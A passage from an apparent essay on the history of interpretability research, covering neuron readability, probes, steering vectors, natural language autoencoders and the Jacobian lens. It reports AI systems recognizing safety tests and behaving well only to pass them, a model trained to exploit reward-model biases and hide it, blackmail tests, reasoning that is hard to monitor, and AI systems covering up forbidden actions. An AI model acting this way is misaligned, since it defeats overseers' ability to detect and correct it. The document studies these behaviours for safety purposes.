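In language models, Cammarata counts poles, where earlier researchers counted neurons. A neuron's poles are the positive and negative sides of its activation, and each can respond to different text. In a gated neuron like Llama's, up · x can be negative, so the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. For example, if gate · x is 4, SiLU gives about 3.9. If up · x is 2, the activation is about 7.9, and the neuron adds 7.9 times its outgoing vector to the residual stream. If up · x is −2, the neuron subtracts the same amount.

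In early checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reported similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

Counting a neuron's two poles separately is reasonable, because they send opposite vectors to later layers. But it means that a neuron whose poles detect unrelated things counts as two clean units. This makes the 90% hard to compare with older figures. Cammarata says, for example, that a 2023 OpenAI project he had started found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, labelling tools and scoring had also changed.

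Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixture by what he calls recursive generalization: a neuron first learns one pattern, then develops responses to related ones during training. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy". It later came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These responses might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but someone who followed it through training could see how one led to another.

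In Cammarata's account, the things that share a neuron have a common history, and researchers can learn something from it. In superposition, things share a neuron because they are unrelated, so researchers can learn nothing about them from the combination.

### Removing the weak activations

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in more detail the next month in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The group, which worked at Goodfire and included Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons, called experts.

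At each layer and token, the group kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. But a small rise in loss can hide a larger drop in ability, as the OpenAI study of GPT-4 had shown with SAE reconstructions. Rare behaviour also contributes little to the average loss.

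Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations by their causes and their effects later in the model, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accepted that some neurons really are polysemantic.

AI agents studied the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the group tested in three ways. In one test, a second model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron, and it was right 95% of the time. This test was easy, though, because the other passages were random text, and passages about Colorado are much easier to tell from random text than from passages about Utah.

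In a second, harder test, the group removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description alone. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Unlike the automated scores of 2023, this test measures whether the description captures what the neuron contributes. Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description has identified the right pattern, since a vague one would be little help in writing such texts.

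### Different inputs, one output

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the results of its studies. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Evidence from other groups is therefore useful.

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, published such evidence on 23 November. They studied both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. To read the vectors that neurons add, they used the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which translates a model's internal vectors into words.

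One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model more likely to write "John" both on a prompt about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). It does this when its activation is negative, which subtracts its outgoing vector. The neuron is polysemantic by the usual definition, even though it has the same effect on both prompts. An automated description based on the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name.

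Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This weakens the conclusion researchers drew from the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, though it doesn't contradict the finding itself, because Shone and Dunlap measured something else. *Zoom In* had raised the concern that a weight between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for 25 connections. If the first neuron responds to five kinds of input but always contributes the same concept, the weight stands for only five.

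Shone and Dunlap also tested two other objections to reading neurons. The first was that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different parts of the model. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that a neuron's outgoing vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The second objection was that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that those neurons generally represent related concepts. A fact may therefore be readable even though no single neuron contains it.

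A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons on practical safety tasks. Single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' outgoing vectors to the residual stream changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model. These results matter because they do not depend on anyone's opinion about what counts as a single concept.

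### What counts as one job

The 90% figure does depend on such opinions. Cammarata says it changes with the threshold for weak activations and with how broadly one defines "one thing". For example, one neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone could call that one thing, several related things, or a ship detector with some noise. When Cammarata considered only strong activations in small samples, the share of neurons that didn't respond to an arbitrary mixture of things rose to about 97%.

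The labelling tool can also make mistakes in the other direction. It listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron, but in many of the texts for those jobs the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata reports that close study of supposedly unrelated jobs almost always turns up a connection like this. He may be right, but people who look hard enough for a connection between two topics will often find one. A useful control is to give the same investigators random mixtures of texts and count how often they report a common theme. Automated labels have already misled researchers once, when the features of a randomly shuffled model scored higher than those of the real one.

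A more specific problem is that Qwen could be spreading features over many neurons at low activations, as Elhage and colleagues suspected their 2022 SoLU models still did. The Goodfire experiment limits how much these weak activations can matter for average text, but they could matter a lot for unusual text.

A separate objection concerns the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that safety researchers want interpretability mainly for new situations in which a model may do something unexpected. Neuron descriptions that are good on ordinary text may not carry over to these situations. The post suggests testing them on nonsense, on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Transcoders have the same weakness, as Anthropic's team found with the scrambled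 request for password-stealing software. Neurons have the advantage in such cases that they leave no error terms in the MLPs, so an investigator can at least trace the computation, even if the descriptions are wrong.

Model size is a further difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%, the same amount as in the Goodfire study. In all four families of models without a mixture-of-experts design, the larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total.

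| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, well above the 7.8% in the Goodfire study. Part of the difference is that Tigges and colleagues left one group of neurons untouched because it is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included this group, the same model kept about 18% of its active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorted the tokens before the neurons received them.

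These numbers show how much there is to read, but not that neurons are polysemantic, since a model can use many neurons at once even if each has only one meaning. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features at each token, about a thousandth of the number of neurons the largest Gemma 3 model needs. The comparison is rough because the models are different and the transcoder was much less accurate. Still, a dictionary may be useful as a summary even if every neuron makes sense on its own.

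### Where dictionaries may still be needed

Some results from vision favour learned directions over neurons. In *Local vs Distributed Representations* (2024), Julien Colin and colleagues ran three experiments with 560 participants and found that people could interpret directions from dictionary learning more easily than single neurons, with the largest difference in the deepest layers. In InceptionV1, Gorton used SAEs to find the missing curve detectors and to split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. The flaws that Cammarata found in the later layers can't explain this result, because Gorton studied the early layers, where neurons were already fairly clean.

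Linda Linsefors, who has studied computation in toy models of superposition, takes a position between the two sides in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026). She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. If it were everywhere, interference would produce too much noise, and she thinks correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Space is also much scarcer in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons for each dimension, so their outgoing vectors have to overlap, whatever the neurons mean.

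Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into separate parts. The method yielded fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If each neuron took part in many unrelated computations, one would expect more parts than neurons.

If this is right, SAEs were only partly a detour. SAEs on MLP activations, like those in *Towards Monosemanticity*, were meant to separate concepts that neurons in a modern model may already separate. Other SAEs, like those for Claude 3 Sonnet, were trained on the residual stream, where no single number has to mean anything, so researchers still need some way to find the right directions.

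Researchers who had worked on learned features and related methods were cautious about Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* summarizes three replies from *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2024 transcoder study, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture of interpretability much. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

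The November studies, which came after these replies, are better evidence against the charge of a hunch than against Hilton's objection. Good descriptions of single neurons don't explain how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer. Anthropic's own team has moved away from trying to explain whole models in this way. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards work that could help safety within 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved.

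### Could anyone have done this earlier?

For vision models, this could probably have been done earlier. The weights of InceptionV1 were public, and the circuits team already had the tools to check whether any later neuron read the combination of dog neurons. Standard changes that help deep networks learn, such as residual connections and batch normalization, date from 2015. If changes from that time are enough to make the last layer readable, someone could have trained a cleaner network before *Zoom In* appeared. A hint was public by 2017, when Bau and colleagues found more interpretable neurons in ResNet, which has residual connections, than in GoogLeNet or AlexNet. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that some neurons that "initially seemed inscrutable" turned out to be understandable.

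Language models are a harder case, because the 2026 studies used several things that were not available in 2020.

| What the studies used | When it became available | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in place of MLP outputs | 2017, with the first transformers | Circuits about 100 times smaller |
| Attribution with frozen parts | 2015 in an early form, 2022 for transformers | Choosing the important neurons |
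| Strong open models with gated MLPs | 2023 | All the main language results |
| Labels written by a language model | 2023 | Naming large numbers of neurons |
| AI agents that run experiments | 2025 to 2026 | Writing and testing detailed descriptions |

The largest improvement in the Transluce study required nothing new. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* explained in 2021 why an MLP's activations are more likely to have meaning than its output, so researchers could have compared SAE features with activations rather than outputs as soon as they had SAE features. RelP made less difference, and much of what it required existed by 2022.

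Agents were probably not essential for the main finding either. A researcher needs them to describe hundreds of thousands of neurons, but can estimate what share of neurons is readable from a few hundred. Anthropic's team had judged small samples of neurons by hand in 2022, but looked only at the texts that activated them. Geva's group had been reading neurons' outgoing weights since 2020. Someone who combined the two methods could have found neurons like the one for "John", whose output explains its inputs. Cammarata's account of branching also has an earlier source, a subsection of a 2021 paper he had worked on. Following neurons through training requires saved copies of the model, and Olsson's group had 200 for each of its small models in 2022.

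The main uncertainty is whether newer models have neurons that are easier to interpret. The Transluce group suggests that gated MLPs may let a network hold more features while keeping its activations sparse, and that mixture-of-experts models increase this effect. If so, neurons may really have been harder to interpret in 2020, and researchers were right about the networks they had. The language models with the worst results, GPT-2 and Anthropic's one-layer model with 512 neurons, had no gates. But those studies also used weaker tests, so their results can't separate the effect of the model from that of the method. Researchers could test this directly, with little compute by current standards, by applying the 2026 tools to GPT-2 or training two models that differ only in their gates.

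Researchers could have found small neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B before Anthropic published its attribution graphs in March 2025. The model, which both the Transluce group and Shone and Dunlap studied, came out in July 2024. By then, researchers had SAEs to compare with, automated labels and a way to estimate effects from gradients.

### Unnecessary, and knowably unnecessary

None of the neuron methods uses the equations of superposition or the features of an SAE, so the two middle steps were not technical prerequisites for tracing circuits through MLPs. That doesn't mean researchers in 2022 should have skipped them, because the best measurements available were evidence against relying on neurons. Most neurons in ordinary language models failed Anthropic's test that year, and those in its one-layer model did even worse in 2023.

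The 2026 studies also relied on work from the supposed detour. The Transluce group took its test and much of its code from Marks and colleagues' study of SAE features, and its most persuasive example from Anthropic's transcoder graphs. Without SAEs, the group would have had nothing to compare neurons with when it called them equally sparse. Researchers could have built other tests, but that would have taken time.

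Researchers could have known only part of this earlier. In 2020, the circuits team could have checked its only example of superposition in a circuit and trained a better image classifier. Either result would have given researchers a reason to doubt that networks mix concepts to save neurons, though not proof that language models would be readable. From 2021 on, a fair comparison with neurons would have taken any group working on learned features very little work. A few researchers, including Geva's group and Wes Gurnee's, kept studying neurons throughout, but they were a minority in a small field. A second small team assigned to test neurons on each new generation of models could have noticed the change even if nobody had predicted it.

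## 2025 to 2026: useful methods outside the sequence

Researchers trace circuits, through transcoder features or neurons, to explain how a model computes its answer. A company about to release a model often needs to know less, such as whether the model is cheating or has recognized a safety test. By 2026, AI companies were getting much of this information from methods that don't break the computation into parts.

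### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. To build one for deception, researchers collect activation vectors x from honest and deceptive text, then train weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w · x + b)

is close to 1 for the deceptive text and close to 0 for the honest text. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used probes to study the layers of image classifiers in 2016. By 2021 they were the usual way to look for grammatical information in language models.

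A simple probe needs only one dot product per token, so a company can run it on a great deal of text. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, below an AI reviewer, two further stages of automated investigation and a human response. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, which means earning a reward by cheating on a task. Single neurons can also serve as detectors without any training.

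A steering vector changes a model's behaviour. Researchers subtract the model's activations on one kind of text from its activations on another, and add a multiple of the difference to the residual stream:

v = average x with the property − average x without it

new x = x + αv.

A negative α pushes the model away from the property. Researchers did similar arithmetic with word vectors in 2013, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Nishant Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from GPT-2 in 2022, and in 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues made them by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another.

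Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay, describes how Anthropic used steering vectors on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In tests before the model's release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the best vector from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The essay also raises a difficulty with such experiments, which have to rule out the possibility that the intervention itself caused the bad behaviour.

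### An autoencoder made of language models

Probes and steering vectors are useful only when researchers know what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes an activation in ordinary prose without researchers having to specify what to look for.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The reconstructor receives only z and produces a guess ĥ at the original vector. Training reduces the average error

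L = ‖h − ĥ‖².

A sparse autoencoder has the same goal, but someone then has to interpret its features.

The researchers give the verbalizer an activation h by putting a placeholder token in its prompt and replacing that token's vector with a scaled copy of h. The reconstructor is a copy of the model that stops at the layer h came from. A final weight matrix converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into ĥ.

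The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression. The group trained the verbalizer with reinforcement learning instead, because it chooses one word at a time and the error has no slope with respect to such a choice. The reward is −‖h − ĥ‖². In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. For example, if "a historical text" leads to an error of 0.4 and "Korean court records, in the middle of a title" leads to 0.2, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write descriptions like the second.

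The group measured success by

share explained = 1 − L / (average squared distance of h from its mean).

Always guessing the mean gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the group first trained both models on text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages and described what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one stopped. Later tests found little sign of a code, because paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French only slightly reduced the share explained. But the initial training may still bias what an NLA writes about, because Opus's descriptions were guesses about another model's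 internal processing.

NLAs also produce false claims. One description of a prompt about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the text, because claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check.

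One way to test these descriptions is to edit them. Opus 4.6, like Claude 3.5 Haiku before it, appeared to plan the rhyme "rabbit" at the end of the previous line. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and used the difference as a steering vector. The model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, the prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Opus more likely to give an odd number. The second experiment is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, because the edit didn't contain the answer.

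### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while their responses had not, and they found such examples in the training data. This is the most convincing result of the audit because the NLA suggested an explanation that the researchers could check without it.

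In another case, the researchers gave Opus an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Opus answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance. An attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran and later outweighed those for 92. The descriptions referred to deception only at the answer, so the researchers thought the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

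NLA descriptions also contained signs that Opus recognized tests without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test for destructive actions while coding, 26% on a popular programming benchmark, and less than 1% in real conversations.

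These percentages depend on an arbitrary rule, and they can be too low. In a test of whether Opus would resort to blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written remarks did. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable. The rate never rose when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and in several cases it fell. It also moved in the expected direction when they used steering vectors to raise or lower the model's awareness of being tested.

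### A planted motive

The auditing benchmark used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which Anthropic had planted a motive. The model's training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and hide this. An AI agent then had to find the cause of the odd behaviour.

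Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs found features for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the motive that connected them. When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented study, they did well without an NLA.

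The NLA's success depended on the choice of layer. It read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier Anthropic research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model didn't mention reward models. So although the method needs no mechanistic findings, this test benefited from one. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model might have to try several layers, which would be expensive.

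### The Jacobian lens

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons' outputs, takes much less computation. Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew, Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

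It improves on the logit lens of 2020, which applies the final table of weights, W_U, to the residual stream at an earlier layer. The logit lens works only if the earlier layer represents a concept in the same direction as the last one. The Jacobian lens estimates how to translate between them. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, here showing how a small change to the stream h at one layer changes the final stream at the same token and later ones. The researchers averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

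J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = W_U · norm(Jh),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. On a single prompt, a representation may promote a word for some incidental reason. The average picks out words that the representation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

Suppose the stream has two entries and W_U reads "rabbit" from the direction (0, 1), but an earlier layer stores the idea as (1, 0). The logit lens gives "rabbit" a score of (0, 1) · (1, 0) = 0. If later layers typically add 0.8 times the first entry to the second, J turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.8), and the score before rescaling is 0.8.

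When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "panic" and "fake". When the researchers removed the representations connected with recognizing a test, the model sometimes behaved harmfully in ways it otherwise had not. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

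In its basic form, the lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, cautions that the space the lens picks out only approximates the one the model reasons in. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the lens did worse than the logit lens at 33 of the 34 layers tested in two small GPT-2 models. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved version that groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results.

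### What the methods inherited

| Method | Earlier form | What it took from the five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Image classifiers, 2016 | Nothing |
| Steering vectors | Word vectors, 2013 | Nothing essential |
| Natural language autoencoders | A proposal from 2023 | Staff, a comparison with SAEs, attribution graphs as a check |
| Jacobian lens | The logit lens, 2020 | Staff and the residual-stream view |

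The Jacobian lens depends on the residual-stream view, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* made central, but the logit lens had used the same structure more than a year earlier. The Jacobian lens also needs no SAE, and calculating slopes is a routine part of training any network. Someone could have computed it for GPT-2 in 2020, but if the failed replication is right, the results would have been discouraging, and the method may have needed larger models to be useful.

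NLAs resemble SAEs in their objective, but autoencoders are decades older than either. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023 and called it a consistency lens. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time as Anthropic's group. A verbalizer needs a language model that can write useful descriptions, so a convincing version would not have been possible in 2020. Compute was less of an obstacle. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 580 chip-hours. That is well below Ameisen and colleagues' estimate for a cross-layer transcoder on a model a third of that size.

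The most obvious link between the attribution graphs and the NLAs is that Ameisen, Batson and Lindsey worked on both. But Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the original NLA method while in Anthropic's Fellows Program, so a newcomer could make an important contribution without having worked through the earlier steps.

### Two teams change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had already moved away from that hope by July, when the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed him. The team now chooses a problem that matters for making AGI safe, finds a task on current models that gives measurable feedback, and tries the simplest methods first. One such task is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

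Google DeepMind gave two main reasons for its new approach. Models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognizing tests and cheating for reward. Progress towards complete explanations had also been disappointing, including in the team's own work on SAEs, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that act over many steps. The team thought AGI within two to five years was likely enough to favour research that would be useful in that time. It did not say that reverse-engineering should stop, and it couldn't rule out that the work would succeed with more time and investment. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) used the Sonnet 4.5 audit to argue for the new approach.

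On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team explained its own shift towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey said one reason was that a model's written reasoning may become a less useful guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason was that AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what had led them to do so.

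Both teams attribute the change partly to what models can now do. They could not have studied hidden awareness of being tested in a 2021 model that had none.

### The case for continuing

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that choosing research by its expected benefits within ten years steers people away from important discoveries like those of Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from smaller improvements, and that people can reduce the risk from AI substantially without understanding intelligence from first principles. The history of science has many examples for both sides, so it doesn't settle how a small field with little time should divide its effort.

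*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on every task, the research that survives will be whatever wins those comparisons, even if it explains little. The essay considers NLAs a failure as explanations because nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that limitation and add that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger in words, although mechanistic techniques can detect it.

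Cammarata offers a different defense of reverse-engineering, arguing that if neurons are already readable, researchers can study the network itself and have AI agents run experiments at scale. That would make full explanations more practical than either team assumed. But neither team's reasons depend only on neurons being unreadable, since both also want results within a few years.

### How much understanding a check needs

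How many steps must build on earlier ones therefore depends on the goal. Researchers needed a model that recognized tests, access to its activations, and a technique that already existed in 2022 to expose the hidden behaviour of Sonnet 4.5. None of the five steps was a technical prerequisite for that work. A complete explanation of the same model would need interpretable units, the connections between them, an account of why attention heads attend where they do, and a way to combine all this across prompts. Some of these results have to build on others, and researchers don't yet have all of them.

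Many safety decisions fall between these two goals. A working check can reveal a problem, but a check that finds nothing is only weak evidence of safety. Even with an NLA, agents that had no access to the training data missed a planted motive at least 85% of the time. Developers could measure and reduce that failure rate with more test models, without explaining the whole network. But a planted motive may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Ruling out every hidden motive would require something much closer to a complete explanation.

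## What set the pace: ideas, people, computing power and models

The five steps took five years, counting from the paper that introduced each one.

| Publication | Date | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In* | March 2020 | – |
| *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | December 2021 | 21 |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | September 2022 | 9 |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | October 2023 | 13 |
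| *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | March 2025 | 17 |

The gaps between steps add up to 60 months. Few steps were technically necessary for the next, so something else must account for much of that time. An effort that started late would already have models to study, and money could buy it engineers and computing power, though it is less clear that money could buy ideas.

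### When the work began

Groups often began their work months or years before they published it. Olah began trying to read weights in 2018, two years before *Zoom In*. Four people had worked on the transformer framework for about a year before its publication in December 2021, so they started roughly nine months after *Zoom In*, and the vision group was still publishing in 2021. Anthropic's April 2024 interpretability update mentions separate teams for dictionary learning, attention and circuits, so people there were working on circuits at least 11 months before the company published its attribution graphs.

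The choice of papers also affects the length of the gaps. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted their first results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) three months after *Toy Models of Superposition* and ten months before Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. Two groups published circuits made of transcoder features in May and June 2024, about eight months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. The other nine months of the last gap went mostly into improving that method and applying it to a commercial model. The dictionary for BERT came out in March 2021, before the transformer framework.

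Sixty months is therefore the most that this sequence can have required. The least could be much shorter.

### A new company and a thousand lines of code

During the longest gap, Olah left OpenAI, where he had led interpretability research, and co-founded Anthropic. The company trained its own language models, and its researchers needed a way to study the models' internal workings.

A researcher can easily read or change a small model's activations by loading the model in a notebook, a program for running code in short pieces, and attaching instructions to it. This stops working when a model is too large for one computer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described Anthropic's solution, a tool called Garçon, in an article released alongside the transformer framework. Garçon runs the model on a server and lets a researcher working in an ordinary notebook read or replace the activations at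 any named point.

Garçon can also do calculations on the server. To find the texts that activate each neuron most, it can run millions of passages through a model and keep only the ten strongest activations for each neuron. Sending every activation back to the researcher would be orders of magnitude slower.

Garçon took only about 1,000 lines of code, although it relied heavily on software Anthropic already had for training models. By December 2021 the team used it for essentially all its interpretability work.

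People outside Anthropic had nothing similar. Neel Nanda left the company to do independent research, found the free tools extremely frustrating, and wrote a library, TransformerLens, whose main features were heavily inspired by Garçon. Nanda writes in its documentation that many important problems need only a small model and a notebook. A lack of tools probably held back outside researchers more than a lack of computing power did.

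More engineers could have shortened the time spent on tools, but extra people would have been less likely to speed up the year of conversations that produced the framework.

### Nine months, then thirteen

Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, from mid-2024, describes the framework and the toy-model paper as needing relatively little engineering, and the theory didn't need a new language model either. The team still needed an idea for the right small experiment, but it was also busy with other projects. Between December 2021 and September 2022, it published its study of induction heads and its attempt to make neurons easier to read.

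Anthropic spent some of the next 13 months on engineering and some on testing several ways of dealing with superposition, including models with only one active neuron at a time. Sharkey's group, meanwhile, concentrated on SAEs and published first.

An SAE has to see its training data in random order, or it may learn patterns that come from the order alone. At first the data fitted on a single graphics processor and shuffling it was trivial. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity* there were 100 terabytes. The team had divided the shuffling among K jobs, each of which read all the data and wrote out its own share of the result. With D terabytes of data, the jobs read

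K × D terabytes in total.

The old method took hours, and later days. In its replacement, each job reads only its own part of the data and scatters it at random over many files. The process repeats on each file until each piece fits in one computer's memory. If a job can hold 100 gigabytes and writes 100 files, three passes are enough for up to 1,000 terabytes. For 100 terabytes, the three passes read 300 terabytes in total, compared with 10,000 under the old method with 100 jobs.

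Fixing this required no new discovery, and the team adapted the method from a blog post. Anthropic was using the article to recruit engineers, so it had a reason to emphasize the shortage, but this is a specific delay that more staff could have reduced.

Anthropic also explains that the team waited to build heavier infrastructure for an idea until experiments showed promise, because many ideas fail. Good results on a small scale justified better software, which allowed larger experiments. Much of what looks like serial dependence on a timeline comes from having few engineers. A richer group could have built the large version before knowing whether the small one would work, and accepted that some of the work would be wasted.

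### From one layer to a commercial model

In the last gap, Anthropic first had to make SAEs work at a larger size. With the 2023 method, large dictionaries often had a higher loss, many features that never activated, or many that were nearly identical. By April 2024 the team had changed the loss to

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. The new version no longer fixes every direction's length at 1, but counts the length in the penalty. The team considered this its most important change. With it and several smaller ones, fewer than 1% of features were inactive at the end of training, and dictionaries with several million features gave no trouble. The problem returned in the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, where most features were inactive.

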